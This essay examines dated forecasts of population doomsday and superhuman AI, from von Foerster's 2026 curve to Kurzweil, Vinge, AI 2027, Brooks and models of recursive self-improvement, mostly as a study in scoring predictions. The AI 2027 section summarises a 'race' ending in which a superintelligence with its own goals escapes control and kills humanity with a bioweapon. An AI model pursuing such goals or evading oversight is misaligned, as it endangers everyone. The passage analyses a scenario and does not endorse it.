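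The curve was bound to fail before that date. Women of childbearing age make up roughly a quarter of humanity. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. From late 2022 onwards, the formula requires faster growth than that.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" made its forecast sound safer than it was. It put the extrapolation at only 4% beyond the last observation, because the predicted date was about 69 years after 1958 and the data covered nearly 2,000 years. That is true in years, but the paper's graph used a logarithmic scale for the time remaining, because the curve becomes a straight line only on such a scale. On that scale, the line from the time of Christ to 1958 more than doubles in length when it is extended to one year before the predicted date.

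The old data were also less reliable than the fit suggests. The formula gives about 95 million people for the time of Christ, while Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the number at about 300 million. They also point out that population figures for past centuries all come from some sort of statistical model. Some of the smoothness of the historical curve may therefore come from those models.

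The margin of 5.5 years measures how precisely the data determine the date if the population follows this kind of curve. It doesn't include the chance that the population will stop following the curve. Even the uncertainty in fitting the curve may be larger than the authors thought. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the curve, and a date near 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

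### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the article in 1961. Some were critical, and von Foerster defended himself vigorously. He wrote a withering reply to one letter, but had to revise it just before it went to press because he learned that the letter's author had been joking.

The full reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", appeared in April 1962, according to Umpleby in *Papers on World Population*. Demographers generally use "projection" for a calculation of what would follow from certain assumptions, and "forecast" for one that is meant to come true. They also build their totals from separate figures for age groups and regions, which lets them anticipate changes in family size, whereas von Foerster's method treated the world's population as a single total.

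For thirty years the formula predicted the total world population well. The table compares its value at the start of each year with the round totals that Johansen and Sornette give up to 1999. The 2022 total comes from the mathematician Sarah Hart in *News just in* (Hart 2026). Growth rates are yearly averages since the previous row.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Record (billions) | Growth on the formula | Growth in the record |
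|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2.0 | | |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 | 7.5% | 1.3% |

In 2020 the formula gave 27 billion people, and there were about 7.8 billion.

World population was ahead of the formula for most of this time. James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Stuart Umpleby reported in the same journal in 1987 that world population was "still ahead of schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993, and Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, also says it worked until the 1990s. These accounts roughly agree. The two curves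 crossed in about 1993, and the gap was obvious within a few years.

But the last two columns show a problem that the totals do not. Hyperbolic growth requires a rising growth rate, and according to Johansen and Sornette the actual rate peaked in 1970, at 2.1% a year. It had been falling for 17 years when Umpleby reported that the population was ahead of schedule. He was right about the total, which was so far ahead of the prediction that slowing growth took two decades to erase the lead. Anyone who checked the growth rate in the 1980s could have seen that the theory was in trouble.

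So the forecast was falsifiable long before its date. It still fails if the date is moved to 2032, the late end of its margin of error. With the other constants unchanged, the formula then gives about 18 billion people in 2022.

### What the failure refuted

The extrapolation is dead, but a failed forecast shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it was false.

Von Foerster proposed that more people produce better technology, which lets everyone live better, and that populations that live better grow faster. He and his students combined the two claims by treating the population growth rate as a rough measure of the standard of living. After 1970 the growth rate fell while living standards kept rising in most of the world, so the second claim was wrong.

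The first part proved more accurate. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with the population for at least three more generations, and it mostly did. Hart cites United Nations figures showing that the world wastes more than a billion meals a day, although 783 million people still suffer from hunger. The fact that technology kept up doesn't prove that population growth caused more invention, since both could have grown for other reasons. But the feedback from people to technology may well be real, and some economists think machines that do research could restore it without more births.

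Fertility has also fallen. Cohen concluded that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Hart reports that women had five children on average in 1960, when there were 32 births a year per thousand people, and now have 2.2, with 16 births per thousand.

Cohen is right about the equation but not about the article. On its last page, the authors call for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. That is almost exactly what happened. (It hasn't stopped growth yet, because people live longer and many of them are still young. Hart expects a peak of 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.)

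The authors overestimated how hard it would be to establish a peoplo-stat. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult, and would get harder as the gap between births and deaths widened. They mentioned laws and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Some governments did use coercion, China's above all, but fertility also fell in countries that never tried it.

In November 1960, a woman from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to von Foerster after reading about his article in *Time*. She had two teenage daughters and a part-time job, and was pregnant again in middle age. If women could have only the children they wanted, she wrote, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Wider access to contraception wasn't the only reason fertility fell, but she had identified a cause that his equation left out and correctly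 predicted the direction of the change.

### Did the authors expect a brake?

As the date approached, *Science* published a reflection by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026), a complex-systems researcher who knew von Foerster, says Birchenall gives a fair account of the model's innovation, successes and final failure but misses the joke. According to Rocha, von Foerster never believed in doomsday and expected some brake on growth to develop. Rocha thinks von Foerster's larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts and regulates itself.

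Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster, so Rocha's account is good evidence of what von Foerster later said he had meant. MacEachern doesn't think the authors believed in the date either. But the article supports a weaker reading than Rocha's. The authors urged people to build a brake, which doesn't mean they expected one. They also boasted that Napoleon could have predicted doomsday to within 30 years and that they could do so to within about ten, which would be an odd way to argue that past data can't predict such a system.

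The question matters because a warning and a forecast fail in different ways. Taken literally, the paper's main claim was that the population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as before. If "as before" means "along this curve", the claim is true by arithmetic, and nothing that happened in November could have refuted it. Time listed more conditions in 1960, including no nuclear war, a cooperative world society and an unlimited food supply. A determined defender could still say that the world never became cooperative enough for a fair test.

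The rest of the article can't be excused this way. The claim that the authors could predict doomsday to within about ten years was unconditional, and it was wrong. People could also check the main condition by looking at the growth rate, without waiting for the outcome. That makes the article's warning much better than "catastrophe unless humanity acts wisely".

### Later dates

Other researchers have since fitted similar curves, often to more than population. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who specialised in sudden breaks such as earthquakes and stock-market crashes, used world population, world economic output and share prices. A simple curve fitted to the population figures put the singularity in 2078. They then added a wave that gets faster as the date approaches, fitted the new curve to eight versions of the data, and settled on 2052, give or take ten years. The result from the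 version that stopped at 1970 was inconsistent with the other seven.

They knew that population growth had been slowing for thirty years, but argued that real singularities are always rounded off. A coin spinning on a table wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In theory the wobble would become infinitely fast, but friction stops the coin first. They said the slowdown since 1970 could likewise be a sign that humanity had already entered the transition to a "new regime".

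The charge of emptiness has more force here, because faster growth before 1970 was treated as evidence that a singularity was coming, and slower growth after 1970 as evidence that it had nearly arrived. If the theory gives both observations about the same probability, neither can count as evidence for it. Johansen and Sornette did make a testable forecast for the Dow Jones index, with a curve that reached 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600, which was below the forecast but fairly close for one made twenty years earlier. It began 2026 at less than half of 100,000.

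Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) propose an even more flexible model in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*. Their equation has one parameter, K, which determines whether a larger population grows faster or slower. With the positive K that fits the decades before the 1970s, the population could become infinite as early as 2053. K is negative from about 1970, which removes that possibility. They call this the most general model of population growth, and they can describe the past 12,000 years with it by letting K change over time. But if K can be changed whenever the trend in the data changes, the model can't rule out much, and it predicts future population only when someone also specifies future values of K.

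In 2020 the economist David Roodman built a hyperbolic model of world output that allows for random shocks. Its median date for output becoming infinite was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run, since output can't become infinite.

Andrey Korotayev tried something more ambitious in Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Kurzweil had published a chart of 27 milestones, which the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Korotayev divided one year by the time from each milestone to the next, which gives a rate of milestones per year. The rate follows this formula almost perfectly:

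milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t).

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had drawn up a separate list from entirely different sources, which gave a date of 2027. With von Foerster's 2026.87, that makes three dates within about two years of each other.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the formula, about half of the time left before the singularity passes between one milestone and the next. Modis's list puts agriculture 11,000 years ago, writing and the wheel about 4,900, Greek democracy about 2,400, and continues to the internet, five years ago. People know and care more about recent events, so nearly anyone who lists the turning points of history will cluster them towards the present. Fitting the formula to such a list puts the singularity shortly after the list was compiled. Panov's and Modis's lists could therefore agree without sharing any sources, because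 both were compiled in the same century.

The formula also predicts four milestones after the internet in 1995, around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, each as important as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution. Nobody set a standard beforehand for what would count, so a believer could easily name four candidates that a sceptic could just as easily reject.

Korotayev thinks there is more reason to read 2029 as an inflection point, where development stops speeding up and begins a long slowdown. He doesn't expect an explosion then. World population growth slowed in a similar way, but more than fifty years before the predicted date of 2026. Kurzweil expects development to keep accelerating, and even a perfect fit to past data can't show which of them is right, just as it couldn't distinguish an exponential from an S-curve. We can therefore infer little about the 2030s from a fitted date of 2029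 unless its author also says whether development will speed up or slow down after it.

### The curve with no special point

Korotayev noticed that Kurzweil calls the milestone curve exponential when it is actually a hyperbola. Unlike an exponential curve, a hyperbola goes to infinity at a specific date, although the data determine the date for this curve only roughly.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used this to object to Kurzweil in a 2006 essay, "The Singularity Is Always Near". If a quantity doubles every two years and we plot its last twenty years with the latest value at the top of the page, the line stays close to the bottom for most of the way and then shoots up, with half of the total rise in the last two years. A graph drawn twenty years earlier would have had exactly the same shape, and so will one drawn twenty years from now, so at each date it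 looks as though something enormous is about to happen. Only the numbers on the vertical axis change, because moving along an exponential curve by a fixed number of years multiplies every value by the same constant.

The bend that people see in the curve comes from the scale of the graph. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is a straight line. As Kelly says, the singularity is always near. Someone who expects one because the curve seems about to become vertical would have expected one at every earlier date too, and will still expect one in 2100 if the growth continues.

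Kurzweil can answer that an exponential curve does reach any particular level on a particular date, and he gets some of his dates that way, including 2059 for his one-cent computer. Such a forecast is testable. But he has to choose the level on grounds other than the curve, and give a reason to think that life will change when computers reach it. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, choosing a level a thousand times higher delays the date by only about ten years.

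## How have forecasts of superhuman machines fared once they had dates?

Von Foerster got his date by fitting a curve. People who forecast superhuman machines have mostly relied on judgement, but several named particular years, so we can check how they did.

In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. The same year, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but by 1985 they still could not.

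When Vinge made his own forecast in 1993, he knew that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out. People can keep repeating "within thirty years" without ever reaching a deadline, so Vinge named calendar years. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and four years remain until the end of 2030. He didn't say how unlikely an event had to be to surprise him. If he meant a chance below 10% for each of those periods, he was giving more than 80% to the years between. If 2030 then ends without superhuman intelligence, a rival who gave that outcome 90% will have given it more than nine times the probability Vinge did.

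The forecast is still open, and it looks much better than it did in 2005. AI systems reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, although no system yet far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work. Some people expect one well inside Vinge's window. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the US government, which predicted AI that matches or exceeds Nobel prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. The essay was sceptical, and the deadline is now only months away.

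Vinge dated his event more precisely than he defined it. One of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was a link between people and computers so close that the users counted as superhuman. He also remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. If that were enough to count as superhuman, the event had already happened by 1993, earlier than he forecast. He obviously meant more than that, but whoever judges the forecast in 2030 will have to decide what would count.

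### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil gave his critics far more predictions to check. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has long lists of them for 2009, 2019 and 2029. By his own count he got 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 right, or 127 of 147 on another count.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took 172 predictions for 2009 from the book and asked volunteers to mark each one as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*). He recruited nine people himself and a second group through Youtopia, a volunteering site. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom marked every statement.

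| Who marked | Predictions for | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 94% or 86% | | |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". That seems fair for the 2009 predictions, many of which were so specific that a random guess would nearly always have failed, so a score of 30% is better than it sounds. The predictions for 2019 did clearly worse, and volunteers rated about half of them plainly false.

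The volunteers often disagreed. Armstrong measured this for the 2019 statements by numbering the marks from 1 to 5 and taking the standard deviation for each statement. It is 0 if everyone gives the same mark, about 1.4 if the marks spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half the volunteers choose "true" and half "false". The average was 0.97. The most disputed statement, at 1.7, was that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". Volunteers who agreed on the facts could still differ over what "everywhere" and "rarely" mean.

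They agreed perfectly on only five statements, and marked all five false. Most of these concerned virtual reality, such as the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through people's eyewear. Two other predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, looked false that year but true in 2020 because of the pandemic. They therefore shouldn't count as successes for the law of accelerating returns.

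Whether a prediction is judged true can depend on the meaning of a single word. Kurzweil expected the typical person in 2009 to have at least a dozen computers on and around their body. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* quote his defence, which counts each core of a processor as a computer. Someone carrying a laptop with four cores and a phone with one has two computers in the ordinary sense and five in Kurzweil's. Five is still short of a dozen, but Kurzweil said that people would exceed a dozen "very soon" and that one could argue a dozen was already typical. The prediction is false under the ordinary meaning of "computer", and nobody in 1999 would have guessed that he meant anything else.

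Scores also depend on how graders divide up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which makes one success out of two, although the only interesting part was wrong. Another reader, who counted a prediction as correct only if every part of it was right, gave Kurzweil 10–20%, compared with about 50% from Armstrong's marks.

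Forecasters can raise their hit rate almost as high as they like by adding easy predictions. Suppose someone makes 40 bold predictions, each with a 20% chance of coming true, and 60 safe ones, each with a 95% chance. The expected score is 8 + 57 = 65 out of 100. Adding another hundred safe predictions raises it to 160 out of 200, or 80%, though the forecaster has shown no more foresight. Hindsight makes it hard to identify and remove the easy predictions. The prediction that "China has also emerged as a powerful economic player" looks safe now, but people were just as confident about Japan shortly before its economy stagnated.

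Vagueness can also make a forecaster's record impossible to score. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded several well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to grade.

Kurzweil's defenders sometimes say that he gets the facts right and the dates wrong. Getting the dates wrong is a serious fault by his own standards. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying rates of change because bad timing so often makes technology businesses fail.

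The kind of delay also matters. If everything arrives ten years late, what he predicted for 2019 will come in 2029, and machines as intelligent as humans, which he predicted for 2029, will come in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, those dates become 2039 and 2059. Neither correction fits all of the record, because his forecasts about software did better than those about hardware and biology.

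Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will match humans by 2029 has three years left to run. It seemed extravagant in 1999, but several of the forecasters discussed below now expect such machines earlier. Kurzweil has kept his date while other people have moved theirs. His forecast of a singularity in 2045 can't fail for another nineteen years, but it will become less likely if no machine matches humans by 2029, because he expects the singularity to build on such machines.

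### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

A larger collection gives some idea of whether these three were typical. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 statements about AI published since 1950. They set aside those that gave no date, such as conditional predictions ("if human-level AI is cheap to run, it will cause mass unemployment") and claims that a particular plan would work. That left 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and they reduced each to a single year.

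The predicted dates were spread over many decades, but more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. If there had really been an even chance of human-level AI within twenty years at every moment from 1952 to 2012, the probability of all three twenty-year periods passing without it would have been one in eight. That isn't overwhelming evidence against such forecasts, but it is a good reason to distrust anyone who says "twenty years" out of habit.

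Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, a popular joke that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. If so, the predicted dates should cluster shortly before the predictors' expected deaths, and younger people should give later dates. Armstrong and Sotala compared each date with the predictor's life expectancy and found no such cluster. The research group AI Impacts later cleaned up the data and found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and the number of years until their predicted date.

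The study's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the database didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how people arrived at their predictions, and they agreed that they had misread it. In the corrected data, people working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. People who volunteered a date in public also gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. So the famous wrong dates are a biased sample of what people in the field believed.

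### *AI 2027*

The most detailed recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025. It follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, month by month. By early 2026, AI assistants make the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding system, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. This only quadruples the pace of algorithmic progress, because the programs still have to wait for experiments to run. *AI 2027* also forecasts benchmark scores, company revenues, China's share of computing power and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington.

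The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, a superintelligence with goals of its own builds an industrial base of robots, kills everyone with a biological weapon and sends probes into space. In the "slowdown" ending, the US government concentrates computing power and brings in outside overseers. The company returns to designs whose reasoning humans can read, and the resulting superintelligence obeys a committee of company leaders and officials. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown as a more hopeful alternative.

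This forecast allows for both catastrophe and something much better, but it is nowhere near empty. Before the story divides, it predicts two years of dated events, and those predictions can prove false whichever ending people think more likely.

A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained fifty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, acknowledged in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but said that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each one is improbable.

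In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) therefore graded the pace of events instead of asking whether everything had come true. They estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. They had expected AI to go from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best score was 74.5%. Their financial forecasts were closer. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion, though its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

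The 65% figure depends on how one averages. Seven of the fifteen individual predictions were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category to keep these from dominating, and got 58–66%. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The group also judged most of its qualitative descriptions to be on schedule, but that is weaker evidence. It admitted that one passage, about companies training AI to follow written principles, was already true when published.

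By August the estimate had risen to 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the rise may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, which included a bad miss on SWE-bench. The update also reports a clear failure, since there was no sign that China had begun to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, as it does in the scenario.

The *AI 2027* forecasters changed their dates during this period, and newspapers often misreported the changes. The year 2027 was the mode in *AI 2027*, the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The most likely year can still have only, say, a 15% chance. The forecasters' medians were later. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that journalists compared the old mode with a new median, which made the delay look bigger than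 it was. It also lists the medians of two of the forecasters.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 2035 |

Kokotajlo first moved his date more than forty years earlier and then delayed it by about four years, so the delay was a small part of the total change. The figure for 2018 is a later reconstruction from a forecast of a 30% chance by 2040.

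In 2026 forecasters moved their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo had expected an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, in late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved this to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

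Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's share would be a factor of only about 1.2.

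The forecasters' own model also did badly. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November. If the estimate is right, a rival who had said 40% would have given the actual outcome more than ten times the probability that the model did. Forecasters can be wrong by expecting too little, even when they are among the boldest in the field, as these were.

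Two features of the new forecasts will make them harder to score. Since August they have been conditional on developers going as fast as the technology allows, so a deliberate slowdown would leave the forecasts untested. Their definition of a superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would keep if it had to give up either the AI or all its human researchers. No company is likely to face that choice, so judges will have to guess what a company would do.

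### A sceptic keeps score

Sceptics seldom give dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including two critics of AI, the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle. Both are famous for arguing about what computers can do rather than when they will do it.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for fifty years, is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a given year, some no earlier than a given year, and some not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050.

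In January 2026, Brooks reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that his predictions had held up pretty well, though he had been a little too optimistic. That summer, he settled seven more ahead of their dates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), leaving nineteen open and none due before 2030. For example, he had predicted that electric cars wouldn't reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

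Six of those seven were "no earlier than" predictions, and he counted all six as correct. The seventh, that space companies would be flying tourists on suborbital trips more than once a week by 2026, failed. "No earlier than" predictions are easier to get right because they come true if nothing happens. They deserve credit when other people were confidently promising the opposite, as many were about driverless cars in 2018. But a high score on them mainly shows that new technology spreads slowly, and one can believe that and still expect machines to surpass us in mathematics.

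One of Brooks's own predictions is also open to dispute. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's taxis appear to offer this already. Brooks objects that the company's staff can step in remotely when a car gets stuck, which isn't what people meant by "driverless" in 2018. This is a reasonable point about the technology, but a passenger in a car with nobody in the driving seat might still judge that the prediction has failed.

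He also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. He admits he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the date. Language models are themselves a form of deep learning, so a strict grader might not count the prediction as a success.

A forecaster's record depends on what they choose to predict. Brooks was surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by 2026, a growth rate he puts at 38% a year. He had made no prediction about its launch rate, so the surprise didn't lower his score. He also nearly predicted that Bitcoin would fall to $200, but sensibly decided against it because he knew nothing about the subject.

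The dates for Brooks's boldest predictions are still ahead. He expects no robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. If *AI 2027* is right about the next few years, both predictions could prove wrong long before those dates.

### What a missed date costs

A dated forecast contains two claims, that some process will produce superhuman machines and that it will do so at a certain speed. Hanson made this distinction in 1998, when he wrote that even if faster processors speed up progress, Vinge's dates don't follow until someone says by how much. So when a date passes without such machines, believers can reasonably keep the first claim, but they have to admit they were wrong about the speed.

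To see the effect of missed deadlines, consider three hypotheses. Under "soon", the process works and has an 80% chance of producing superhuman machines by each deadline that believers announce, if it hasn't already. Under "slow", the process works but the chance is only 10% each time. Under "never", it doesn't work. Suppose someone initially gives "soon" a probability of 40% and each of the others 30%, and then three deadlines in a row pass without superhuman machines.

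| Deadlines missed | Soon | Slow | Never | The process works (soon or slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 12% | 42% | 46% | 54% |
| 2 | 3% | 43% | 54% | 46% |
| 3 | 1% | 42% | 57% | 43% |

The calculation is the same as for the two forecasts for 2060. After the first miss, for example, "soon" has 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 out of a total of 0.65, or 12%.

One miss lowers the probability of "soon" by more than two thirds, but lowers belief in the process only from 70% to 54%. That belief keeps falling with each further miss, so a believer who announces each new deadline with the old confidence is behaving as if the first row still applied.

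The table presents all three deadlines as if they came from the same theory, but misses by different people can't simply be added together. Good's missed deadline is little evidence about Kurzweil's trends in computing, and the two men's dates shouldn't be counted as repeated trials of one method.

Not every change of date is a postponement of this kind. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is certain to arrive by the end of 2034 and equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2025. The median is the end of 2029. If two years pass without AGI or any other news, eight years remain and the median moves to the end of 2030. This one-year slip follows from the original forecast, so the forecaster has made no mistake.

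Other evidence can also raise confidence again after missed deadlines have lowered it. Someone whose confidence had fallen to 43% after three misses would return to about 75% after seeing evidence four times as likely if the process works as it would be otherwise. Good was wrong about the twentieth century, but if machines are now speeding up the design of better machines, as METR's estimate suggests, that is evidence for his intelligence explosion despite the missed date.

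## What should be visible beforehand if a singularity is coming?

A singularity forecast can be tested before its predicted date by working out what would change in the lead-up to a singularity and checking whether it is changing. This is easiest with Good's intelligence explosion, because it depends on one feedback loop, in which better AI does more of the research that produces better AI.

### The research loop

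Let A stand for the level of AI technology, and L for the amount of research labour, human or machine, that goes into improving it. Economists often assume that the growth rate of A is proportional to

L^x × A^(−b).

The exponent x describes how much extra labour helps. If x is 1, twice the labour gives twice the growth rate, and a lower x means researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent b describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, so that L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(x − b).

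Suppose x is 1. If b is 0.5, every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 1.41, which makes growth hyperbolic. After ten doublings, the growth rate is 32 times what it was. If b is 2, every doubling halves the growth rate, so after ten doublings it is about a thousandth of what it was. Machines do the research in both cases, so automating research isn't enough to cause an explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good's argument.

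The thesis therefore depends on whether x is larger than b, which people can try to measure. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a statistical test. Researchers would plot AI's speed of improvement against its level, both on logarithmic scales, and measure the slope. A slope above 1 means the growth rate is rising. With x at 1, the slope is 1.5 if b is 0.5, and 0 if b is 2. Someone who claims that a singularity is under way has to find a period when the slope was above 1 and limits such as memory and electric power weren't holding AI back. Ruling one out requires a slope of 1 or less in every period.

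Economists have begun to estimate how strong the loop is. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of general AI ability, and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. By this estimate the loop is still too weak, but it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will soon be strong enough.

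In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research labour as a single quantity. That would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates AI's capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, research is still held up by the tasks that humans must do, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

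An explosion requires each doubling of the total research done so far to more than double both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli's best estimates are 3.45 doublings for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the efficiency figure could plausibly be anything from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random, an explosion followed 49% of the time.

Even if 1.07 is exactly right, growth would accelerate only slightly at first. In the long run of Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by about 5% (2^0.07), so the growth rate would double only after some 14 such doublings. The model also leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which might slow the loop further. These results are uncertain, but the same method would have counted heavily against an explosion if AI's efficiency had hardly improved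 for years.

### Thorstad's doubts

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the loop can stay strong for long enough. He argues against the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. In one of Bostrom's models, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong starts out improbable and needs very good evidence.

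He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easily caught fish go first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because companies made up for an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research.

Falling research productivity, as in the example of chips, is compatible with an explosion. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over that period. An eighteen-fold rise in the effort required is then only about 14% more effort per doubling, which corresponds to a b of about 0.2. If each doubling had also doubled the research labour, labour would have grown much faster than the effort required. That didn't happen because transistors don't do research, but AI might. The dispute is therefore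 about whether AI can add research labour faster than ideas get harder to find.

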